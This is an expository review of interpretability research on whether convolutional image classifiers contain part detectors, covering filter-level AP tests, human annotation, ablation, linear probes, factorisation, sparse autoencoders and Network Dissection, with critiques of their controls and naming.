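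Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues measured how well each filter in their main network, a version of AlexNet, worked as a part detector. Other researchers had trained this network to classify ImageNet photographs and then trained it further to detect 20 kinds of object, using boxes drawn around the objects but no information about parts.

They began by counting every peak in a filter's feature map as a detection. A peak was any position where the activation was higher than at its neighbours, however small the value. The activation served as the detector's confidence, and the peak's receptive field, a square of pixels, gave the detection's location and size.

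This square is usually a poor fit. In the fifth layer it covers most of the object, so it can't mark an ear, and a leg is not square. The researchers therefore trained a regressor, a simple formula that predicts numbers from other numbers, to turn each square into a box that fits the part. For a peak at position (x, y), it predicts

new x = x + w₁ · g and new width = w₂ · g

and does the same for y and the height. Here g is a list of 11 numbers: the x and y coordinates of the peak's receptive field, and the activations in the 3-by-3 block around the peak. The weights w₁ and w₂ come from training on the true boxes, with a separate regressor for each pair of filter and part. If a filter always fires at the top of a leg, the regressor can learn to move the box down and stretch it.

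After removing duplicates, they compared the boxes with the true ones and counted a detection as correct if its IoU with a true box was at least 0.4. They then scored each detector by its average precision (AP), which is higher when the detector finds more of the parts and ranks correct detections above false ones. Suppose the photographs contain three tails and the detector makes four detections, which are right, wrong, right and wrong in descending order of confidence. When it finds the first tail, 100% of the detections so far are correct, and when it finds the second, 67% are. The missed tail counts as 0%. The AP is the average of these three percentages, about 56 out of 100.

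A part can look very different from one photograph to the next, and one filter may respond only to some of its appearances. The researchers therefore also searched for sets of filters that work well together, pooling the detections from each set. The fifth layer has 256 filters, which gives far too many possible sets to try, so they used a genetic algorithm, a search method that imitates evolution. It starts with 200 random sets of about five filters each. In each of 100 generations, it scores every set by its AP, favours the better ones, mixes pairs of them and adds random changes.

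Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues deliberately made the test easy:

- The regressors learned from the true boxes of the parts.
- The genetic algorithm chose sets by AP, the same measure that the results report.
- The network saw only the inside of each object's true box and a thin margin around it, so a detector had few chances to fire on the background.
- The photographs were ones that had already trained the network.
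- The researchers merged fine distinctions, such as front-left and back-left wheels, and dropped parts that were tiny or had fewer than ten examples.

A low score is hard to blame on the test after all this help, while a high score needs a closer look.

### A third of the parts

Without the regressor, the best single filter in the fifth layer had a mean AP of only 6.1 across the 105 parts. With it, the mean rose to 19.0, and combining filters in sets chosen by the genetic algorithm raised it to 24.2. The gain depended on which filters were combined. Pooling all 256 gave 9.2, and combining those with the best individual scores gave 18.8, no better than a single filter, apparently because the best filters tend to find the same examples of a part.

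The researchers counted a part as present in the network if the best set of filters reached an AP of 30, a level they call generous, and 34 of the 105 parts passed. They also tried a looser test, which required only that a set find more than half the examples of a part, no matter how often it fired elsewhere, and 71 parts passed. For the 37 parts that passed only the looser test, some set of filters usually responds when the part is there, but it also responds to many other things. Such a response may be useful to the network, but it is a weak basis for telling a user that the network detected a tail.

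Individual parts varied enormously, as this selection shows.

| Part | Best filter in layer 1 | Best filter in layer 5 | Best set in layer 5 | Filters in the set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat head | 16.8 | 53.9 | 59.1 | 10 |
| Horse leg | 6.3 | 23.4 | 33.0 | 14 |
| Cat tail | 1.0 | 2.2 | 6.1 | 24 |
| Person's head | 6.6 | 58.2 | 58.2 | 1 |
| Horse torso | 48.7 | 65.2 | 72.3 | 29 |
| Bottle body | 73.0 | 81.0 | 87.3 | 25 |

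The first three rows differ in ways that matter for an explanation that mentions a face, legs and a tail. One filter detects cat heads fairly well, and adding nine more helps only a little. No single filter reaches 30 for horse legs, though a set of 14 just does. Even a set of 24 filters is almost useless for detecting cat tails. The filters also detect eyes and headlights poorly.

The scores in the bottom two rows may overstate what the filters detect. A first-layer filter is 11 pixels wide and can respond only to something like an edge or a patch of colour, yet with a regressor's help one scores 73.0 for bottle bodies and another 48.7 for horse torsos. The researchers note that these scores drop to zero without the regressor. A bottle's body nearly fills a photograph cropped to the bottle, and a horse's torso is usually a large area near the middle. A regressor given the position of a peak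 can probably place a passable box around either with little information from the filter. A detector based on position alone would have been a useful comparison.

The figure of 34 is for sets of filters, so single filters need their own count. The paper lists separate scores for 27 parts of seven classes. Ten of these parts pass with a set from the fifth layer, and seven pass with a single filter. Three of the seven (bottle body, horse torso and cow torso) also pass with a single first-layer filter, so their scores are weak evidence of part detectors. The other four are bicycle wheels, cat heads, people's heads and people's hair. These results suggest that single filters that reliably detect parts exist but are uncommon, though the seven classes may not be typical of all 16.

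The main network had learned to detect objects, so the results might not apply to classifiers. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues repeated the test on five other networks.

| Network | Task it learned | Mean AP, best sets in the last convolutional layer |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | Classifying ImageNet, then detecting objects | 24.2 |
| AlexNet | Classifying ImageNet | 23.2 |
| AlexNet | Recognising scenes | 18.1 |
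| AlexNet | Detecting objects, without ImageNet | 18.2 |
| VGG16 | Classifying ImageNet, then detecting objects | 26.1 |
| VGG16 | Classifying ImageNet | 22.1 |

The ordinary classifiers did almost as well as the object detectors. The scene network did worse, which would be expected if networks learn about parts when parts help with the task, since a beach can be recognised from its sand and water. The network trained without ImageNet probably scored low simply because its training set was too small.

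### Asking people what each filter responds to

PASCAL-Part doesn't label every part. A filter that responds perfectly to car door handles would look like a failure, because nobody outlined the handles. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues therefore ran a second study in which people could name whatever they saw.

For each of the 256 filters in the fifth layer and each of the 16 classes, an expert annotator looked at the ten pictures of that class that activated the filter most, with the active regions highlighted. If the same thing was highlighted in at least seven of the ten, the annotator named it and said whether it was a part, background or something else. Two annotators shared the work, and when they judged the same pictures, they chose the same type of answer 79% of the time.

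On average, 7% of the filters responded to a part of the class in question. Another 3% responded to background such as grass or road, and 10% to other things, including colours, textures, pieces of a part and groups of parts. For 78% of the filters, the annotators found nothing they could name.

These percentages make part detectors seem rarer than they are, because they are averages over classes. An annotator will count a wheel filter as a part filter when looking at cars but not when looking at sheep. The share of filters that respond to some part of at least one class must be higher than 7% unless the same 18 or so filters respond to parts in every class, which seems unlikely for classes as different as cats and potted plants.

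However, judging a filter separately for each class can hide the fact that no single part name fits it. One filter responded to wheels in pictures of cars, legs in pictures of cows and paws in pictures of cats. Each label was reasonable for its class, but none fits all three. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues suggest that the filter might respond to something more abstract that people don't notice. Perhaps it responds to whatever an object stands on. Or it may be polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated things. If a system labelled this filter "leg" after looking only at animals, its explanations would sound sensible for cows but be wrong for cars.

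The annotators found filters for 59 of the 105 parts in PASCAL-Part, compared with the 34 that passed the AP test. They also named more than two dozen parts that PASCAL-Part does not include, such as bicycle spokes, bottle necks and the bellies of several animals. The higher count makes sense because a filter only had to respond consistently in seven of its ten best pictures, and nobody counted its false alarms elsewhere. Looking at a filter's nine strongest responses applies much the same standard, which may explain why early visual inspections gave such a favourable impression.

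Ten parts passed the AP test but not the human test. Four were animal torsos, for which the annotators preferred narrower words such as "belly" and "back". Another four were sides of vehicles, which hardly count as parts, and the last two were a bottle's body and an aeroplane's stern.

### The filters that matter most

Most of a layer's filters might contribute little to any given class, so a low share of part filters needn't mean that parts are unimportant. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues tested this by ablating one filter at a time and recording how far the score for the correct class fell, averaged over all pictures of the class:

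importance of a filter = average of (original score − score without the filter)

A filter counted as discriminative for a class if its importance was more than two standard deviations above zero. On average, 9 of the 256 filters qualified for each class. The exact number doesn't mean much, because the cutoff almost ensures a short list. If the importances followed a bell curve centred on zero, about six filters would qualify.

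A further experiment gives better evidence that these few filters matter. Switching off all the discriminative filters for a class lowered the average class score, originally 69.2, by 48.6, while switching off all the others, around 247, lowered it by 28.8. The two drops add up to more than the original score, so the groups don't contribute independently, but the smaller group clearly has the greater effect.

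The researchers then looked up what the annotators had said about the discriminative filters.

| What the filter responds to | All filters | Discriminative filters |
|---|---|---|
| A part | 7% | 40% |
| Background | 3% | 4% |
| Something else that people can name | 10% | 30% |
| Nothing that people can name | 78% | 18% |

About four of the nine most important filters detect parts, whereas nine filters picked at random would include fewer than one part filter on average. Many of the filters under "something else" respond to a piece of a part or to several parts together. The most important filters are concentrated on the wheels for bicycles, the head for cats, and the body and legs for horses.

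Part-based explanations may still be accurate even though 78% of the filters in the study respond to nothing nameable. An explanation only has to describe the filters that the decision depended on, and parts are far more common among those. The network is also unlike the invented dog classifier that relied on grass, since background filters make up only 4% of its important filters.

However, the figure doesn't show that part-based explanations are right, because it depends on the names annotators gave the filters, which they based on each filter's ten strongest responses within a class. An explanation that lists only parts would also leave out more than half of the important filters, as well as the 247 others that together account for a drop of 28.8. For a cat, the evidence for an explanation that mentions the head is much stronger than the evidence for one that adds the tail.

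### Large parts look important and are easier to detect

If networks learn the parts that are useful for classification, the most useful parts should have the best detectors. To check, Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues blacked out each part in the photographs and recorded how far the class score fell. Doors and wheels mattered most for cars, and windows for buses. The torso mattered most for horses and cows but less for cats and dogs. The researchers suggest this is partly because photographs of pets are often close-ups of the face.

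Across the 105 parts, importance had a correlation of 0.65 with AP, where 1 is a perfect match. The researchers conclude that networks learn detectors for the parts that matter. But a part's size had a correlation of 0.87 with its importance and 0.7 with its AP, and there are simple reasons for both. Blacking out a torso removes far more of the horse than blacking out an ear, so the score should fall further even if the network has no concept of a torso. Large parts are also easier to detect under the IoU rule. A box 10 pixels too far left has an IoU of 0.82 with a part 100 pixels across, which passes, but only 0.33 with a part 20 pixels across, which fails.

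The standard formula for a partial correlation estimates how much of the link between importance and AP remains among parts of equal size:

(0.65 − 0.70 × 0.87) / √((1 − 0.70²) × (1 − 0.87²)) ≈ 0.12

Because the published figures are rounded, the true value could be anywhere from about zero to a little over 0.2, so size could account for nearly all of the link. Importance may still have an effect, since a large part may be worth learning because it is large and easy to see. The best evidence for the researchers' conclusion comes from the exceptions. Bicycle wheels, motorbike wheels and people's heads cover only about a fifth of the object, yet they have APs of around 60 and are among the most important parts of their classes. The comparison between all filters and the discriminative ones doesn't depend on these correlations.

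### Newer networks

All of these part-detection results come from two old networks, AlexNet (2012) and VGG16 (2014). Nobody seems to have published the same AP test on ResNet (2015) or on ConvNeXt (2022), a convolutional design that borrows ideas from more recent kinds of network. The figure of 34 parts out of 105 therefore shouldn't be applied to either.

Related experiments give little reason to expect that filters in newer networks are easier to name. Zimmermann and colleagues tested nine networks, including ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt-B, and none was easier for people to predict than GoogLeNet, which dates from 2014. Their test measures how well people can understand a filter from examples, so a filter that detects a texture could score as well as one that detects a leg.

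*On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022) applies Network Dissection to ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt. This method names filters by comparing them with labelled regions of pictures. Most of the filters that received a name detected whole objects or scenes. In ConvNeXt, and within the blocks of layers that make up ResNet-50, the share of features with a clear name tended to rise when the researchers mixed filters into new combinations. Examining single filters may therefore miss some of the parts that these networks represent.

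## Parts represented by several filters together

A layer can contain information about a part even though none of its filters detects that part. The filter that responds to the part may also respond to unrelated things, or the evidence may be spread over many filters that are each poor detectors. An investigator then has to combine filters, or divide up the responses of one, to find the part. These methods usually detect parts better than single filters do, but they also give the investigator much more freedom, and a search with enough freedom can find a signal that matches a part, such as a tail, even if the classifier never uses that signal.

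### Filters with several meanings

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a unit in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues reject the idea that the three share a visual property people overlook, which Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues suggested for their filter for wheels, legs and paws. They point out that the unit's synthesised pictures show a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts as separate things. Synthesised pictures can mislead, but whiskers and car bonnets have no obvious property in common that most other objects lack.

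Olah and colleagues suggest that training produces such a unit because networks spread features across many units to fit in more features than they have units. Olah and colleagues call this superposition. Fong and Vedaldi (2018) similarly point out in *Net2Vec* that a layer usually has far fewer filters than there are things to represent in a complex scene. AlexNet's fifth layer, for example, has 256 filters, but ImageNet has 1,000 classes, most of them with several parts.

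A polysemantic filter doesn't have to mean that information is lost. Imagine a layer with three filters, each of which is either on (1) or off (0). Filter A responds to cat legs, cat faces and car fronts, B only to cat faces, and C only to car fronts. Now compute

leg = A − 2B − 2C

The result is 1 for a leg and −1 for a face or a car front. The layer therefore distinguishes legs from faces and car fronts, although someone who examined its filters one at a time would conclude that it has no leg detector.

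A weighted combination of this kind is called a concept direction. The activations at one position in the picture are a list of numbers, which we can treat as a point in a space with one axis per filter. The weights (1, −2, −2) are an arrow in that space, and the score measures how far the point lies along the arrow. A single filter is the special case where the arrow runs along one axis.

### Learning a direction from labelled pictures

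The simplest way to find a concept direction is to train a linear classifier, often called a probe, on photographs with and without the part. Fong and Vedaldi average each filter's feature map over the whole photograph and compute

P(part) = σ(b + Σ w(k) · ā(k))

where ā(k) is the average activation of filter k, and σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the weights w and the constant b, and the weights give the direction. Other researchers use such directions to estimate how sensitive a class score is to a concept.

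This probe learns only whether the photograph contains the part somewhere. A direction for pasture would do well at picking out photographs with cow legs. Fong and Vedaldi therefore also trained weighted sums to mark where the concept is:

1. For each filter, they found the threshold T(k) that its activation exceeds at only 0.5% of positions across all the pictures.
2. They replaced each activation with 1 if it was above the threshold and 0 if it wasn't.
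3. They learned weights for the filters and marked the part wherever the weighted sum was positive.

As a formula, the map is

M(i, j) = σ(Σ w(k) · [a(k, i, j) > T(k)])

where the square brackets stand for 1 or 0. During training, a mistake on a pixel of the part costs more than a mistake elsewhere. Most parts are small, so the sum could otherwise do well by marking nothing.

Fong and Vedaldi tested their weighted sums mainly on AlexNet, using more than 60,000 pictures with annotations for 1,197 concepts, 234 of them parts. They measured the IoU between the marked regions and the annotated ones. On average, the weighted sums beat the best single filter, and for some colours their IoU was up to four times as high.

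To see how many filters a concept needs, they kept only the filters with the largest weights, positive or negative, and retrained the weights. For parts, the IoU peaked at 8 of the 256 filters in the fifth layer, similar to the 10 and 14 filters that the genetic search chose for cat heads and horse legs. Objects needed 16 filters and colours 128.

Fong and Vedaldi calculated the IoU only over pictures that contain the concept, so it can miss false detections in other pictures. Photographs of cat legs often include the cat's face, so training would adjust the sum to exclude faces, but few include cars. A "leg" direction that also marks car fronts could therefore get a high IoU and mislead anyone who used it to explain a photograph of a car. Fong and Vedaldi's probe for whole photographs doesn't have this problem, since half of its test pictures lack the concept.

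Net2Vec also learns only one set of weights per concept, which *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions* (2023) calls a single global vector. It has to use the same weights to detect a raised tail and a tail curled around a sleeping cat. If the two activate different filters, one weighted sum of their activations may not detect both.

### Splitting one filter into several parts

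Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2018), in *Interpreting CNN Knowledge Via An Explanatory Graph*, divide up filters rather than combining them. A filter late in the network may respond to both the head and the neck of a horse, so its feature map has several peaks, some of which may be noise. The researchers sort the peaks by position, assuming that a real part keeps a steady distance and direction from other parts.

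They treat each filter as a mixture of patterns. The probability of finding activation at position p is

P(p) = Σ P(V) · P(p | V)

where the sum runs over the filter's patterns V and one dummy pattern that absorbs noise. P(V) is the same for every pattern. P(p | V) is highest at the place where related patterns in the next layer up predict that V should be. Suppose a head pattern sits at (100, 60) and ears usually appear 20 pixels above it. A peak near (100, 40) then goes to the ear pattern, while another peak of the same filter, further down, goes to a neck pattern or to the dummy. The method begins with the top layer and works downwards, and it needs no labelled parts. For VGG16, Zhang and colleagues allowed 20 or 40 patterns per filter, depending on the layer.

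They checked whether each pattern stayed in the same place on a bird's body. They measured its distance from the bird's head, back and tail in the 20 pictures where it responded most strongly, and calculated how much these distances varied. For VGG16, the typical variation was 0.064 of the picture's diagonal, compared with 0.140 for the peaks of whole filters. In a 224 by 224 picture, these are about 20 and 44 pixels. For ResNet-50, the variation was 0.085 for the patterns and 0.133 for the filter peaks.

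This test favours the graph, since the method selects peaks for their steady positions. In a second, more convincing test, Zhang and colleagues gave several methods three labelled examples of an animal's head and measured how accurately each located heads in other pictures. On birds, the graph's patterns had a normalised error of 0.086, compared with 0.233 for the best other method. However, they had first tuned each network to distinguish one category of object from background, so an ordinary classifier with a thousand classes might give less tidy patterns. Neither test shows whether the network's decision depends on the patterns.

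### Factorising the activations

Net2Vec needs annotations for every concept, but factorisation doesn't. CRAFT, which Thomas Fel and colleagues published in 2023, cuts photographs of one class into crops, records the activations for each crop, and applies non-negative matrix factorisation:

A ≈ U · Wᵀ

Each row of A holds the activations for one crop. Each column of W is a concept, given as a list of filter weights, and each row of U records how much of every concept a crop contains. No entry may be negative, so the method can only add concepts together to build a crop's activations, much as a dog is made up of its parts. In the layer with filters A, B and C, a leg produces the activations (1, 0, 0), a cat face (1, 1, 0) and a car front (1, 0, 1). Factorisation could recover all three as separate concepts, even though filter A is active in each. People then name each concept by looking at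 the crops that contain the most of it.

Factorisation aims to rebuild the activations, and a small error in the activations can still have a large effect on the class. Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues (2025), in *FACE*, therefore add a second term to the quantity that the method minimises:

½ ‖A − U · Wᵀ‖² + λ · KL(h(A) ‖ h(U · Wᵀ))

Here h is the rest of the network after the chosen layer. KL measures how much h's class probabilities change when it receives the rebuilt activations instead of the original ones, and λ sets the weight given to this change.

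Bhusal and colleagues found this problem when they took photographs that ResNet-34 had classified correctly and gave the rest of the network the rebuilt activations instead of the originals. For photographs of trains, the network still classified 40% correctly with CRAFT's activations and all of them with FACE's. On ImageNet, an older factorisation method called ICE rebuilt ResNet-34's activations more accurately than either, but changed the class probabilities most. The researchers also removed concepts from the activations, starting with those each method ranked most important, and scored how quickly the network's accuracy fell. FACE scored 0.891 and CRAFT 0.752, so the concepts that FACE ranks highly seem to matter more.

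CRAFT and FACE can give different explanations of the same network. For ResNet-34's rabbit class, CRAFT's most important concept is the head and FACE's is the fur on the body. For the class "gray hair", the crops that illustrate the top concept show hair with CRAFT, the forehead with ICE and facial features with FACE. Bhusal and colleagues regard FACE's explanations as closer to the network's reasoning, and their deletion scores support this. But people chose the words "head" and "fur" by looking at crops, and the researchers didn't test how well people understand the concepts.

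### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a layer's activations using a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. In the version that Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained, an encoder computes the features z from the activations x, and a decoder rebuilds the activations from the features:

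z = max(0, W_enc · x + b_enc) and x̂ = W_dec · z + b_dec

Training minimises the average squared difference between x̂ and x, plus 0.01 times the average size of the features. The second term pushes most features to zero. The autoencoder has many more features than the layer has filters, which is meant to let it separate the meanings of a polysemantic filter.

Sharma's classifier was a small ConvNeXt that recognised 70 families of aircraft with 92.2% accuracy. Its last feature maps had 7 by 7 positions and 768 filters, so each photograph produced 49 lists of 768 activations. The autoencoder turned each list into 8,192 features. On new photographs, it reproduced 99.8% of the variation in the activations.

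To interpret the features, Sharma looked at the 50 patches that most activated each one, then picked eight features that seemed to match recognisable parts, such as landing gear, cockpits, passenger windows and the struts between a biplane's wings. None of the eight responded cleanly to a single part. The feature for one kind of landing gear also responded to engines, and all of its top 50 patches showed Boeing 737s. Three of the eight features had top patches from only one family of aircraft. A feature like that might detect the landing gear of a 737, or it might detect any visible part of a 737.

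Sharma then ran two tests on the eight features, testing each feature on its top 50 patches. In the first, Sharma blurred either the patch itself or the 3-by-3 block of patches around it, and compared the result with blurring a random place in the same photograph. In the second, Sharma left the picture unchanged and set the feature to zero, either at one position or at all 49, with a randomly chosen feature as the control. Sharma measured the effect of zeroing against activations that the autoencoder had rebuilt without any change, so that the autoencoder's errors would not be counted as effects of the feature.

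| Change | Drop in correct logit | Drop with random control | Predictions changed | Changed with random control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blur one patch | 0.478 | 0.080 | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Blur 3-by-3 block | 4.503 | 1.074 | 22.0% | 4.5% |
| Zero the feature at one position | 0.007 | 0.000 | 0% | 0% |
| Zero the feature everywhere | 0.098 | 0.000 | 0% | 0% |

Blurring the regions the features picked out had a much larger effect than blurring random regions. Zeroing the features themselves had very little effect and never changed a prediction. The contrast is greatest for a feature that mostly responds to flap track fairings, the pods under an airliner's wing. Blurring the block around its top patches changed 54% of the predictions, but zeroing the feature everywhere lowered the correct logit by only 0.012.

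Sharma's explanation is that the evidence for an aircraft is spread over several features and places, so no single feature is decisive. This fits the numbers and would also explain why removing a feature at its strongest made so little difference. For example, the autoencoder might have split the fairings between several features, so removing one would leave the others in place. Sharma proposes removing groups of related features, which would test this.

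The two kinds of change differ in size, though. A 3-by-3 block covers almost a fifth of the picture, and blurring it disturbs every feature that depends on that area. Zeroing a feature at one position was bound to have little effect, because the classifier averages all 49 positions before its final layer.

The controls are also fairly weak. A random region may be mostly sky, so the blurring test partly compares aircraft with background. A random feature out of 8,192 is probably already inactive, in which case setting it to zero changes nothing. The blurring results are good evidence that the regions matter, but not that the classifier relied on a feature for fairings.

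### Sparse features and human annotations

Sharma named features by looking at their strongest patches. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, instead compared features with attributes that people had already marked, including 312 attributes of birds. Their autoencoders worked on transformer versions of CLIP and DINOv2 rather than convolutional networks, so the results are only indirect evidence about convolutional classifiers. The method would work for those classifiers as well.

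Klotz and colleagues counted a feature as active or inactive for each picture and scored its match with an attribute by

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose 60 pictures show birds with striped bellies, and a feature is active on 40 pictures, 30 of which show those birds. Its precision is 30/40, its recall is 30/60, and its F1 is 0.6.

The researchers also searched for small groups of features. The search picks the feature that best matches the attribute, sets aside the pictures it accounts for, and looks for another feature to match the rest. The group counts as active if any member is. Groups of up to three features consistently matched the annotations better than single features. When they allowed up to 20 features per group, half of the bird attributes needed no more than five.

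This rule works well when the autoencoder has split an attribute by appearance, for example into striped bellies on sparrows and striped bellies on woodpeckers. It works less well for the researchers' hypothetical example of one feature for stripes and another for bellies, because a group of those two would be active for any belly, striped or plain. Even the best groups fell well short of linear probes trained on the annotations, so the autoencoders recovered only some of the available information.

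A feature can match an attribute because the two tend to occur together. To check for this, Klotz and colleagues used an image generator to change one attribute of a bird, such as turning a plain breast into a spotted one, and produced 2,933 pairs of pictures. They then calculated

score = (change in features for the added attribute) − (change in features for the removed attribute)

If the "spotted" group switches on in 60% of the pairs and the "plain" group switches off in 50%, the score is 0.6 − (−0.5) = 1.1, out of a possible 2. A second set contains 2,534 pairs made by removing whole objects from ordinary scenes.

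The two tests sometimes disagreed. For TopK, a common type of autoencoder that keeps only a fixed number of the strongest features for each picture, the match with bird annotations kept improving as the researchers increased the number of features to 2,048, but the score on edited pictures peaked early and then fell sharply. Features in the larger autoencoders matched the annotations better but responded less reliably when the attribute changed.

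### Why a freer search proves less

Some of these matches will occur by chance. Suppose someone labels ten photographs "tail" or "no tail" by tossing a coin. A feature that is on or off at random has a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching all ten labels. Sharma's autoencoder has 8,192 features, so if all of them were random, about eight would match perfectly. A probe can fit random labels even more easily. With 256 weights and a constant, it can reproduce almost any labelling of 257 photographs.

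A probe can also find real information that the classifier ignores. Take again the invented network with two features and a dog logit of 3a₁. If a₂ happens to follow tails exactly, a probe for tails will be right every time, on new photographs as well as old ones, although tails have no effect on the logit. Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, prove that training doesn't rule this out. Under their assumptions, a network with enough features that has reached the best possible result computes

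h(z) = A · z + ν(z)

where z lists the true variables behind the picture, which could be parts. The final layer uses only the first term, a linear mixture of the variables. The second term lies in directions that the final layer ignores, so training puts no limit on what it contains.

Finally, different decompositions can fit the same activations equally well. The earlier layer produced (1, 0, 0) for a leg, (1, 1, 0) for a cat face and (1, 0, 1) for a car front. Factorisation can use these three lists as its concepts. It can also use (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), which are the original filters, and describe a cat face as the first concept plus the second. Both sets reconstruct every activation exactly, without negative numbers. FACE's extra term can't distinguish them, because both give the same class probabilities.

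Sparsity favours the first choice, under which the leg, face and car front need only one concept each. But the sparsest answer may be wrong. Suppose filter B also responds to balls of wool. A leg beside a ball of wool then produces (1, 1, 0), the same as a cat face. With all directions scaled to length 1, the autoencoder's penalty is about 1.41 for describing this as a face and 2 for describing it as a leg and some wool, so the autoencoder will describe it as a face.

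Zhou and Klindt give a condition that rules this out. If at most k variables are active at once, no combination of 2k or fewer may cancel out in the activations. Otherwise, two different sets of k variables could produce the same activations. The example meets this condition if only one variable is active at a time, but not if two can be, because leg and wool together produce the same activations as face alone. The parts of an animal usually appear together, and a late layer's receptive fields are large enough to cover several of them. Nobody knows the true variables in a real network, so the condition can't be checked directly.

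### Held-out pictures, random controls and repeated runs

The standard way to guard against accidental matches is to test on pictures not used in the search. A direction fitted to coin tosses will do no better than guessing on new pictures. Fong and Vedaldi used training pictures to choose both their weights and their best single filters, and reported scores on other pictures. For parts, those scores fell once the sums included more than eight filters, probably because the extra weights fitted peculiarities of the training pictures. But testing on new pictures does not help with the second feature of the invented network, because its link with tails is real.

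Random controls show how well the method would do without training. Klotz and colleagues repeated their measurements with an untrained autoencoder and with random activations. The match with annotations dropped clearly, and the score on edited pictures fell almost to zero. Three measures from earlier research distinguished the controls less well. One hardly changed, another did not change on the bird pictures, and a third was higher for the untrained autoencoder than for the trained ones. Untrained autoencoders also matched the annotations better when they had more features, so the researchers subtracted the untrained score before comparing autoencoders of different sizes. Schmalwasser and colleagues also used random concept layers as a control.

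If several decompositions fit equally well, repeated runs from different starting points may give different ones. Bhusal and colleagues ran each method five times, and FACE's deletion score for ResNet-34 on ImageNet varied by only about 0.011. The score is therefore stable, but the concepts could still differ between runs, as they do in the two factorisations of the three-filter layer. A better test would match each concept in one run to the most similar concept in another and count the close matches. Sharma's results come from a single autoencoder, so a second one might not contain the fairing feature.

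Concepts that appear in every run are less likely to be an arbitrary choice among equally good alternatives, but they can still reflect a bias in the method. For example, an autoencoder biased toward fewer active features will wrongly identify the leg and the ball of wool as a cat's face in every run.

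## How features are given names

To build a probe for tails, a researcher chooses the word first and then searches for a direction that fits it. With filters, factorised concepts and sparse features, the researcher starts with a feature and the pictures that activate it, and has to find words for what those pictures have in common.

Suppose the photographs that activate a filter most strongly all show the lower half of a brown dog on a lawn. "Leg", "dog leg" and "brown fur above grass" describe them equally well, so these photographs don't show which name is right. The names do lead to different predictions about other photographs. A horse's leg on sand should activate the filter only if "leg" is right. A black dog's legs on a carpet fit both "leg" and "dog leg", and a brown rabbit crouching in a meadow fits only "brown fur above grass". If a program chooses the name from a list, the right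 one may also be missing. A program that has to choose between "leg", "tail" and "wheel" will choose one of them even for a filter that responds to the shadow under the dog.

### Letting people choose the words

In *Interactive Naming for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, Hamidi-Haines, Qi and colleagues (2018) let annotators make up their own names. For each of 12 bird species, they added a small network to a species classifier and trained it to reproduce the species' score from five features instead of the original 4,096, with almost no change in accuracy. For each photograph, they kept the features that together supplied at least 90% of the evidence in favour of the species, usually about two, and made a heat map of the region behind each one. Five annotators then sorted each species' heat maps into groups and named the groups. They could leave out any map that made no sense to them.

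For most species, the annotators left roughly 20% to 40% of the maps unnamed, and they largely agreed on which ones. Some of these maps highlighted the edge of the photograph or a patch of background with no clear meaning. Because of the unnamed maps, most annotators could name every important feature in fewer than half of the photographs.

The annotators agreed more on how to group the maps than on what to call the groups. Hamidi-Haines and colleagues compared pairs of annotators on the maps that both had named. When each group could match only one of the other annotator's groups, 78% of the maps fell into matching groups, and when a group could match several smaller ones, 91% did. But the names of groups matched one to one had the same meaning for only 57% of the maps, or 98% when pairs such as "wing" and "open wing" also counted. One annotator's "eye" corresponded to another's "head",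 "eye" and "head and wing".

The choice between "eye" and "head" affects what a user expects to happen when the eye is covered. For one annotator, 88% of the explanations for the black-capped vireo were just the word "eye". An expert might reasonably worry about a classifier that looks only at eyes, but that worry would depend on one person's choice of word.

Annotators also named individual maps rather than whole features, so an annotator could call the same feature an "eye" in one photograph and a "wing" in another. On average, an annotator's most common name for a feature applied to only a little over half of that feature's named maps.

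### Matching filters with outlined concepts

Sorting heat maps by hand is too slow for a network with thousands of filters. Bau, Zhou and colleagues, in *Network Dissection*, automated the work with Broden, a collection of pictures labelled with 1,197 concepts. People had outlined the objects, parts and materials pixel by pixel, while labels for scenes and textures applied to whole pictures. A program added the names of colours. The method names a filter k in four steps:

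1. Run all the pictures through the network and set the threshold T(k) as in Net2Vec, so that only 0.5% of the filter's activations exceed it.
2. Scale each feature map up to the size of the annotations and mark every pixel where the value reaches T(k).
3. Calculate the IoU between the marked pixels and the pixels labelled with each concept.
4. Give the filter the name of the concept with the highest IoU, as long as it is above 0.04.

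The formula for the third step is

IoU(k, c) = Σ |M(k) ∩ L(c)| / Σ |M(k) ∪ L(c)|

where M(k) is the set of marked pixels in a picture, L(c) is the set labelled with concept c, and the vertical bars count pixels. The sums run over all pictures that have labels of the same type as c, such as part labels.

A score of 0.04 is very low. Suppose legs cover 10,000 pixels in the whole collection, the filter marks another 10,000, and 800 pixels belong to both. The IoU is 800/19,200, or just under 0.042, so the filter counts as a leg detector although 92% of the area it marks lies outside the legs. But the 0.5% threshold limits how high a score can go. If legs cover 2% of all pixels, a filter that marks 0.5% of pixels, all of them on legs, will score only 0.25.

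Bau and colleagues controlled well for accidental matches by replacing the 256 filters in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet with 256 random combinations of them that preserved all the information. The number of different concepts matched fell by 80%. If almost anything could pass the 0.04 threshold, the random combinations would have matched about as many concepts as the filters did.

In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, a longer version of the study, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) counted filters by type. In the last convolutional layer, people could interpret 194 of the 256 filters, and 114 of them were for objects and only 16 for parts. The third and fourth layers had 13 and 17 part filters, and the first two had none. The network was an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes. Whole objects are probably more useful than their parts for that task,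 so the counts may not apply to a dog classifier.

The researchers also showed people the 15 pictures that activated each of these filters most and asked whether a name described most of the highlighted patches. For part filters in the last convolutional layer, people accepted 75% of the names from Network Dissection and 88% of the names that other people had written. These figures exclude filters that nobody could interpret.

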